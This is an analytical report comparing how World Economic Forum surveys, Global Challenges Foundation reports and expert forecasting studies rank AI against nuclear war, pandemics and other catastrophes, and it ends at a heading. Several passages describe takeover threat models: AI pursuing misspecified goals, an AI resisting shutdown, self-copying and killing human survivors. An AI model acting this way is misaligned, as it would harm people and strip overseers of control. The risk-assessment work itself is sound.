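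The third part deals with military AI. Systems could misidentify targets or behave unpredictably in conditions they weren't trained for, and an enemy could corrupt their training data. The Forum is especially concerned about speed. If an automated warning system mistook a missile test for an attack, an opponent's system might respond before any leader could intervene, and a technical error could start a war. Governments may still deploy such systems before testing them properly because they fear rivals will deploy them first. Small groups could also use AI to design biological weapons.

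The Forum recommends large-scale retraining, closer monitoring of jobs and public trust, and shared minimum safety standards for military, biometric and other high-stakes systems. It says such standards would require cooperation like that behind the safeguards on nuclear and biological weapons. In the 2024 edition, respondents could choose up to three of nine approaches to reducing the risks from AI. National and local regulation was chosen by 54%, and research and development by 51%.

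### Business leaders' answers by country

The Forum's separate poll of more than 11,000 business leaders, the Executive Opinion Survey, gives a different picture of the next two years. The Forum ran it between March and June 2025 and ranked the risks in each economy by the number of people who put them among their country's five biggest threats. AI reached the top five in 20 of the 116 economies:

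| AI's rank | Economies |
|---|---|
| 1st | Germany, Kuwait, Viet Nam |
| 2nd | Ghana, Saudi Arabia |
| 3rd | Indonesia, North Macedonia, Oman, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates |
| 4th | Georgia, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, United States |
| 5th | Belgium, Kenya, Kosovo, Romania, South Korea |

South-East Asia stands out with five entries and the Gulf states with four. AI ranked fourth on average across South-East Asia. It did not reach the top five in Britain, France, Canada, Japan or India. The survey did not cover mainland China.

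Business leaders in these 20 economies answered a different question from the respondents who ranked AI 30th in the short term, so the results do not necessarily show that the business leaders were more worried about it. They chose five threats to one country instead of scoring every risk to the world. A harm that is modest by global standards, such as the loss of an important export industry or many office jobs, could easily be among a country's five biggest threats. The Forum did not ask the business leaders why they chose AI, so it is unclear whether those in Germany and Viet Nam feared the same thing.

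The national results are also less precise than the global ones. The survey averaged about 95 respondents per economy, so a few answers could move a risk into or out of the top five. Differences in recruitment may also affect the rankings. The Forum's partner in 12 economies was Dynata, a commercial survey company. AI ranked in the top five in five of those economies, compared with 15 of the other 104.

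### The age of the 2026 results

Both surveys closed before October 2025, so the ranks of eighth, 30th and fifth reflect opinion from late summer 2025 and do not account for any AI development in 2026. They were still the Forum's latest in December 2026. The Forum published its last three editions in January, so if it keeps to that schedule, newer results will appear in January 2027.

It is hard to predict how much the ranks will change. AI's two-year rank stayed between 29th and 31st through three surveys while its capabilities and use grew quickly. But infectious disease jumped in the Forum's ranking after Covid-19, which showed that a single dramatic event can change the ranking far more than years of gradual developments.

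## The Global Challenges Foundation's reports, 2015 to 2026

The Global Challenges Foundation has asked specialists to write about a few dangers that could kill a large part of humanity, whereas the World Economic Forum surveys well-placed people on how worried they are about AI. The foundation's 2015 report put the probability that AI would permanently end civilisation within a century at between 0 and 10%. Its 2026 edition does not estimate a probability for AI and covers only its use in military decisions.

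László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), a Hungarian-Swedish financial analyst, founded the Global Challenges Foundation, which holds that the greatest threats to humanity come from the world's failure to deal with them effectively. In his preface to the 2015 report, he complained that scientists and journalists concentrate on the most likely outcome of each danger, so politicians had never asked what probability of a global catastrophe they would accept. He also pointed out that no global body could make the decisions these dangers require. He wanted the reports to inform leaders and the public and so speed up countermeasures. The reports therefore argue for stronger international cooperation as well as describing risks.

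Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were the 2015 report's main authors. Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, and Pamlin wrote and edited the rest. They criticised the Forum's reports for recording perceptions of risk without clearly defining probability or impact, and for giving little or no attention to unlikely but enormous dangers, including AI.

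### What "infinite impact" means

Pamlin and Armstrong considered only risks that could have an "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They also set a lower bar, the "infinite threshold", for damage large enough to start a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact. Their working criterion for this threshold was harm to two billion people.

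They chose the word "infinite" because the usual ways of pricing a risk stop working at this scale. Richard Posner, an American judge, had valued human extinction at $600 trillion by pricing each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubling the total to allow for everyone not yet born. That sum gives future people very little weight. People have farmed for about 12,000 years, and if humanity lasts another 50 million years, more than 99.9% of its history is still to come. Economists usually discount future harm, partly because investments made today can leave later generations better off, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

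Taken literally, the word "infinite" would make the risks impossible to compare. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so an asteroid strike and a nuclear war would count as equal risks. Pamlin and Armstrong said they did not mean the word mathematically. In practice they compared the risks by probability alone, which makes sense only if every infinite impact is equally bad.

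### How twelve risks reached the list

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, led a literature review. His team listed 178 books and reports and found 40 publications that discussed at least three global dangers. It could obtain 22 of these, and it added ten of the Forum's reports, which it counted as one source. Climate change appeared in 21 of the sources and AI in 11. The team also looked at 19 organisations that worked on several global dangers, of which 13 worked on climate change and five on AI.

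These counts measure how much attention a danger received, which is a poor guide to how serious it is. The team used them to find candidates. To stay on the list, a risk also needed some published evidence that it could have an infinite impact, and people had to be able to reduce its probability or its damage.

Risk researchers in Oxford and financial experts at the London office of the insurer Munich Re reviewed the result in separate workshops in January 2014. They removed no risks and added one, the collapse of the global economic and political system, although they knew of little research on how it could have an infinite impact.

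The criteria excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts, because nobody could do anything about them, and tsunamis and genocides, because they had always stayed within limited areas. They also excluded cyber warfare, which had never caused mass casualties and which Pamlin and Armstrong treated as part of warfare in general. Pamlin and Armstrong considered unemployment a problem of a different magnitude. Many of the AI harms that the Forum's respondents might have had in mind were therefore too small to count.

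Pamlin and Armstrong sorted the twelve risks into four groups:

- **Current risks** are those where decisions made today can lead directly to an infinite impact.
- **Exogenic risks** come from nature. People cannot yet change their probability but can limit the damage.
- **Emerging risks** come mostly from technologies that were not advanced enough to pose a severe threat in 2015 but probably soon would be. AI belonged to this group.
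- **Global policy risk** covers bad world governance, such as a global dictatorship.

### Why AI was on the list

Armstrong used "AI" to mean a system with general abilities comparable to a person's, which did not exist in 2015. Developers could copy such a system at will and run it faster as computers improved. If it became good at computer research, it could improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier. Armstrong feared, as Russell did in the Forum's reports, that such a system would pursue a badly specified goal at people's expense.

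Armstrong thought AI was unique among the twelve risks because it was more likely to cause extinction than a smaller disaster. He reasoned that an intelligent system would turn on people only if it expected to win, and that one able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors.

Armstrong allowed for a milder future in which extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Many AI systems of different abilities would then coexist, and the main dangers would be economic disruption and warfare using AI. Military AI was a minor part of the chapter, and Armstrong suggested that armies might build in more safeguards than other developers.

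### The probabilities of 2015

Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the probability of each risk over 100 years, except for climate change, where they used 200 years because its effects take so long to appear.

| Risk | Group | Probability of reaching the infinite threshold | Probability of infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | Current | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | Current | 5% | 0.005% |
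| Global pandemic | Current | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | Current | 0.5% | No estimate |
| Global system collapse | Current | No estimate | No estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | Exogenic | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Supervolcano | Exogenic | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | Emerging | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | Emerging | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | Emerging | 0–10% | 0–10% |
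| Unknown consequences | Emerging | 5% | 0.1% |
| Future bad global governance | Global policy | No estimate | No estimate |

AI's rank in this table depends on which end of its estimated range, 0% to 10%, is used. At 10%, it ranks first and is a hundred times more likely to have an infinite impact than the next risk, the category "unknown consequences", but at 0% it ranks last.

AI is also the only risk with the same figure in both columns. Dividing the second column by the first gives the chance that a disaster past the threshold permanently ends civilisation. That chance is about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 50,000 for a pandemic, since a pandemic would leave buildings, power stations and farmland intact for the survivors. For AI it is close to 100%, because the experts Pamlin and Armstrong relied on assumed that a system able to do the lesser damage could also do the greater. AI's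 large lead at the top of its range depends as much on this assumption as on the 10% figure.

### Why AI got a range and asteroids got a precise figure

Asteroids hit the Earth regularly, so scientists can test their assumptions by dating and measuring craters. NASA also publishes the chance that each known object will hit the planet. An asteroid at least 5 km across hits about once every 20 million years. The figure of 0.00013% per century amounts to about one infinite impact every 77 million years.

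Astronomers had solid evidence for that number, but it has many decimal places only because it is small. The supervolcano figure looks just as exact, but Pamlin and Armstrong called the estimates behind it rudimentary, and the endnote that should give its sources lists none.

There were no AI catastrophes to count, and nobody could describe a working general AI in detail or set out the steps from the technology of 2015 to a catastrophe. Pamlin and Armstrong warned that the only estimates came from a small group that included many people with a passion for the subject. They cited a 2008 survey by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel, including its readers' comments. This evidence justified a wide range better than a single number.

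*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, explains why the subject is so difficult. Anything that could cause human extinction has either been very rare or has never happened. Researchers can estimate the frequency of rare events, such as asteroid impacts, from a long enough record, but an AI event that could cause extinction has never happened.

Pamlin and Armstrong deliberately put such unequal estimates in one table. They thought that decision-makers ignored these risks partly because nobody had quantified them, and that a rough figure would at least give experts something to correct. They called the numbers placeholders, said that some could change by orders of magnitude, and planned to refine them through expert elicitation and simulations. To show how far readers could trust each figure, they also rated every risk on three scales: how well researchers understood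 the steps leading to disaster, how much data they had, and what kind of estimates existed. News stories and slides that quote the percentages can easily omit these ratings.

### Objections to the figures

The journalist Clive Cookson reprinted the percentages without the ratings in *Twelve ways the world could end*, but he explained that the range for AI was wide because nobody knew whether the danger was real. He considered the probabilities very conservative because the risks can trigger one another. Extreme warming, for example, could cause an ecological collapse and a failure of global governance. A table that lists each risk separately does not show how much more likely a disaster becomes when several risks interact.

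Cookson would also have added radiation from space and a threat from an alien civilisation, which he suspected were both more probable than a supervolcano. Pamlin and Armstrong had left out gamma-ray bursts because nobody could prevent or survive them, and had counted hostile aliens among the unknown consequences. The list therefore excludes dangers that people can do nothing about, so its twelve risks are not simply the most likely ways for the world to end.

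Armstrong told Cookson for the article that "putting the risk of extinction below 5 per cent would be wildly overconfident". Apart from AI, the eight risks in the table with a figure for infinite impact add up to about 0.14%. Armstrong must have thought that AI, or one of the three risks without an estimate, accounted for nearly all of the danger. Readers could not have learned this from the table, where AI's range starts at zero.

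### The 2016 edition

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote the next edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. Four of the five worked at the Global Priorities Project and the fifth at the Future of Humanity Institute. They replaced infinite impact with a much lower threshold, counting any event that might kill a tenth of the world's population, then about 740 million people, even if the world later recovered completely.

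According to the science news site IFLScience, they also divided the risks more simply, into dangers that could strike at any time and those that were unlikely in 2016 but could become more significant. AI belongs to the second group. Sebastian Farquhar, who directed the Global Priorities Project, said such dangers probably would not happen in any one year but could reshape the world disastrously.

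This approach suits AI better than a percentage does. An expert who cannot choose between 0 and 10% can still judge that a danger is small today and likely to grow. That judgement is enough to decide when to act, because precautions have to be ready before the technology arrives. However, this simpler method cannot show whether AI is ten times or a thousand times more dangerous than another risk in the same group. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discussed what could be done about the risks and who should do it.

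### From superintelligence to military decisions

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Annual Report* (2023), which covers the risks of 2022, still had a chapter titled simply "Artificial Intelligence". It came after chapters on weapons of mass destruction and pandemics and before those on asteroids, climate catastrophe, supervolcanoes and ecological collapse.

The 2026 edition by Rockström and colleagues covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and AI in military decision-making. In his foreword, the foundation's strategic adviser Jens Orback calls these five the most threatening of today's global catastrophic risks. The foundation now uses that term for anything that could endanger a large share of the world's people on more than one continent, but it doesn't specify a number of deaths.

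The AI chapter has changed in both subject and author. Armstrong, who wrote the 2015 chapter, studied the behaviour of future superintelligent machines. Denise Garcia, who wrote the 2026 article, is a professor of political science at Northeastern University in Boston and a member of an international commission on the responsible use of AI in the military.

Garcia writes about decision support systems, programs that several countries already use to analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. She sees much the same weaknesses in them as the Forum sees in military AI generally, and adds that commanders may accept a recommendation without checking it because the systems work so quickly.

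In this account, the gravest danger arises when states connect AI to nuclear weapons. A false alarm of the kind the Forum describes could then start a nuclear war. AI could also make a government doubt that its own weapons would survive a first attack, which would give it a reason to fire early in a crisis. Even without superintelligence or goals of its own, AI could cause a nuclear war by being wrong or acting too fast when two nuclear powers distrust each other.

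### Arguments for and against the narrower subject

There is a good case for this change. In 2015, AI was the risk that Pamlin and Armstrong understood least, because nobody could trace the steps to a disaster. People can trace those steps for military AI, where a known type of system makes a known type of error that leads to nuclear war, whose effects scientists have studied for decades. The narrower entry is also much clearer than the Forum's, which covers any harm from AI.

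Military AI also fits the foundation's purpose. Szombatfalvy wanted governments to make decisions together, and they already have forums where they can do so on this subject. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017, but they decide by consensus and have produced no binding agreement. More than 50 states have endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI, and a 2024 UN resolution on the subject won 165 votes, with two against. Campaigners can push for specific next steps, such as a treaty or a shared method for assessing the risks.

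The first objection to the new entry is that it leaves out Armstrong's reason for putting AI on the list in 2015, which was that people might lose control of a system more capable than themselves. The military chapter does warn that humans could become observers of a war they can no longer stop, but this is a loss of control over a war, not over AI in general. One reason for setting the original danger aside has also weakened. There was no general-purpose AI to study in 2015, but millions of people now use such systems every day, and researchers can test how they behave.

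The military entry also fits the foundation's definition poorly. A targeting program that kills civilians by mistake does grave harm but does not threaten a large part of humanity. Of the harms that Garcia describes, only escalation to nuclear war clearly does, and the edition's chapter on weapons of mass destruction already discusses how new technologies can lead to it. In British officials' terms, this makes AI more a driver of the risk of nuclear war than a separate risk.

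The foundation's web page for the 2026 edition labels the chapter on military AI "Artificial Intelligence", so readers could also easily conclude that military use is the only way AI threatens humanity, or that the foundation has judged the other ways and found them minor. Separate entries for AI in war and for the loss of control over advanced systems would avoid this. The second entry would rest on weaker evidence, but the foundation accepted weak evidence in 2015, when it published a range of 0 to 10% and explained why it could not give a better estimate.

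## Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe beside other catastrophes

Pamlin and Armstrong hoped that expert elicitation would eventually replace the placeholder figures in their table. Few researchers have tried it for several dangers at once. Three sets of estimates use the same probability scale for AI, nuclear war and pandemics: an informal survey from 2008, one philosopher's table from 2020 and a forecasting tournament from 2022. In all three, AI ranks first or joint first as a cause of human extinction or a comparable loss, but estimates of its probability over roughly a century range from 0.38% to 10%.

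### The Oxford conference survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire answered by people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Respondents gave their best guess of the chance that each of eight dangers would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. Pamlin and Armstrong later used the results as one of their few sources on AI. The table shows the median (middle) answers.

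| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
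| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

AI ranks seventh of eight risks by its estimated chance of killing a million people, joint fifth for a billion, and joint first for human extinction. As the threshold rises from a million deaths to extinction, the estimated chance for war falls from 98% to 4%, while the chance for AI only halves. The respondents evidently shared the assumption behind Armstrong's 2015 figures, that an AI able to kill a billion people could probably kill the rest.

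The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%, but Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the survey's results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some people left a blank to mean zero. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when a question splits it into parts. They plotted the individual answers but did not state how many people responded. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they were likely to worry about them more than most people do.

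The respondents disagreed on what to do about AI. Some advised governments not to fund AI or other emerging technologies. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the right people would develop these technologies first and understand their risks.

### Toby Ord's table of 2020

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, drew up a similar table by himself. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a hundred years. He used the term to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and lesser disasters from which humanity could never recover.

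Ord put the probability of a catastrophe from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, at 10%, according to Hadshar, who set his figures beside those of the later tournament. Ord gave 3.3% for engineered pathogens, 0.1% for nuclear war, 0.01% for natural pathogens, and 0.01% for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars combined. His total for all causes was one in six, so AI made up 60% of it.

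Ord's figures are his own judgement, so they do not show how far other specialists agree. In his table, a catastrophe from AI is a hundred times likelier than one from nuclear war, but in the 2008 survey it is only five times likelier. Much of this difference comes from Ord's estimate for nuclear war, which is a tenth of the survey's, even though his definition of catastrophe is broader than extinction.

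### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt so far to make such estimates more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They included 89 superforecasters, chosen for their unusually accurate records on short-term forecasting questions, and 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks to humanity, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

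Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts, and the published medians come from the final stage.

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for every question about a year after 2030. Participants also predicted how the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the most accurate predictors scored best. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments, which gave participants a reason to try to persuade one another.

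The institute fixed two thresholds of harm. A catastrophe meant that a danger killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it reduced the world's population below 5,000. For AI and nuclear weapons, the median answers were:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
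| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

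### AI beside nuclear war and pathogens

A group of 88 superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

How AI compares with other catastrophes also depends on the time horizon. Superforecasters estimated that a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but only 2.5 times as likely by 2050. The World Economic Forum's survey used a different method but found the same pattern, with respondents ranking AI near the bottom over two years and near the top over ten.

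The experts' figures put AI ahead of nuclear weapons for both catastrophe and extinction by 2100, but about 30 AI experts gave the AI figures and 13 nuclear experts gave the nuclear ones, so no single panel of specialists ranked the two dangers. People may rate the danger they study more highly than others do, because they know more about it or because worried people choose to study it. There is some sign of this in the nuclear estimates. Experts from other fields gave the same 8% for a nuclear catastrophe as the nuclear experts did, but only 0.19% for extinction, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure.

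The institute asked about pathogens separately, in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that a public discussion could spread dangerous information. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. Their figures for extinction were 0.01% and 0.0018%. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biorisk experts generally gave higher figures, except for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, which they put at 0.85%.

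The estimates for extinction, or for Ord's wider category of existential catastrophe, compare as follows:

| Estimate | Horizon | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
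| Experts, 2022 | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | Above 0.01% | Above 0.0018% | 6% |

In every row except Ord's, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity. The probabilities themselves vary much more, and the 2008 figure for AI is 13 times the superforecasters' figure. Ord's ratio of AI to nuclear war is about twenty times the superforecasters' ratio, although Hadshar wrote that they agreed on the ratios between dangers. They do roughly agree on the ratio of nuclear war to natural disasters.

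The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Each person's general outlook on how fragile the world is probably affects their estimates for every risk. This is a reason to trust the ranking of the risks more than the probabilities themselves.

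### The arguments behind the numbers

Each team summarized its members' reasoning, and Hadshar collected the arguments about AI. Participants with low estimates doubted that current methods would lead to sufficiently advanced AI this century, and pointed out that past predictions of advanced AI had often failed. They also thought that killing nearly everyone would be extraordinarily hard, because about two million people live in the Sahara and thousands more belong to tribes with no outside contact. They argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would gain nothing by hunting these people down.

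Participants with high estimates replied that an AI could kill people in many ways, including with new pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies that nobody had yet imagined. It might also kill people without intending to, by using up resources they need or by changing the climate to suit computers, which run better in the cold. A single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In these summaries, tiny self-copying machines, treated as a separate danger in 2008, are one of the weapons an AI might use.

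If AI killed 99.9% of humanity, about eight million people would survive. That is far above the 5,000 threshold, so the tournament would count the result as a catastrophe but not an extinction. Much of the sceptics' case concerns the difficulty of killing the last survivors, so it has less force against Ord's wider definition.

The nuclear estimates were also uncertain, despite almost 80 years of experience. Some participants counted no nuclear catastrophes in history, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate tenfold or more. Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Even so, the two groups were much closer on nuclear risk than on AI.

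Participants gave AI high priority even when they thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely. The institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, which put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters considered AI underfunded at the time, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

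### Why debate barely narrowed the gap

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. The AI experts' final extinction estimate was eight times that of the superforecasters, and the institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to find out why.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

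Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

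The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The institute then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Many of the sceptics' doubts concern things that will not become clear by 2030.

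The groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. But the concerned group expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

When the institute extended the period to a thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the gap in the 2100 estimates therefore comes from disagreement about timing and which harms count.

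The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the record of humans arriving on new continents, where many large animals soon died out. The sceptics also distrusted arguments that needed several steps of theory, and they wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated first. A little more discussion is unlikely to settle such a disagreement.

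The original tournament's format also made agreement harder. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described fatigue after months of work, large teams of mostly anonymous users, and slow exchanges in comment threads. But the follow-up study used small groups and video calls and produced almost as little agreement, so the format can explain only part of the disagreement.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

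By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the 2022 forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

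| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters and experts had forecast 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green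 technology. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid progress.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

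Most forecasts have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation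 could take several years. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters expected AI to acquire certain biological capabilities no earlier than 2030, but a separate study indicated that some AI systems already had them.

### What accuracy on AI progress implies about catastrophe

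Faster progress weakens one of the main arguments for low estimates, that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters and experts for their estimates if artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, arrived by 2070. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 among the 78 superforecasters who answered was 1%, up from 0.225%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

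If everyone became certain that such AI was coming, the experts' estimate would therefore still be six times the superforecasters', instead of nine times, and the gap between them would grow from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. Doubt that very powerful AI will arrive explains even less of the sceptics' low estimate in the 2023 study, since they gave a 90% chance of such AI by 2100 and only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe.

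Faster AI progress than superforecasters expected is not enough to show that AI will probably kill us. AI systems would also have to acquire goals that conflict with human survival, have the means to act on them, and meet too weak a response from people. A mathematics score does not test any of these conditions. The forecasters who expected slow economic effects have been right so far, which fits the sceptics' view that society changes more slowly than technology. But eighteen months is a short test of that view, and much of the danger depends on systems that nobody has yet built.

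The institute also checked whether the most accurate short-run forecasters held particular views on the long run. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. But the accuracy score covered questions on many subjects, so someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen would look average. The result therefore does not show whether the people who understood AI progress best were also more worried about AI.

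### Elicitations since 2022

No later study appears to have repeated the tournament's comparison. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts compared kinds of AI risk only with one another. Experts in the institute's study of AI and biology considered how AI might change biological risk, so the study treats AI as a risk driver and does not rank it against other dangers. They thought precautions such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and building safeguards into AI models could bring the risk back close to its earlier level.

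AI's rank among elicited probabilities therefore still rests on answers that participants could last change on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. AI already ranked first for extinction, so a higher estimate would not change its rank there. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, superforecasters put AI at about half the probability of nuclear weapons, so doubling the AI figure would make the two about equal. Their follow-up answers on general intelligence suggest that they might raise their estimates by that much, although the institute asked them only about extinction.

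New comparisons may soon become much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, which would take a team of superforecasters weeks and thousands of dollars to answer. It is still unclear how far this success extends to less traditional questions. A system trained on questions that resolve within months would face the same problem as superforecasters when asked about 2100.

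### Who the respondents were

Critics of the tournament have focused on its experts. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The movement tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a grave danger. The institute had recruited experts partly through the movement's online forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. One commenter on the institute's announcement wrote that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

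The institute accepts that its experts do not represent their fields. Its best defence is that it published the experts' and superforecasters' medians separately, so readers can discount either. Superforecasters are also a selected group, and they earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within about two years. Those questions are very different from whether humanity will be extinct by 2100.

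Another commenter noted that some of the best performers in a 2023 forecasting contest, including the public forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, though he acknowledged that the sample was small. At the time of Hadshar's comparison, Metaculus's estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 3.99%, between the estimates of the tournament's two groups.

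### Percentages and odds

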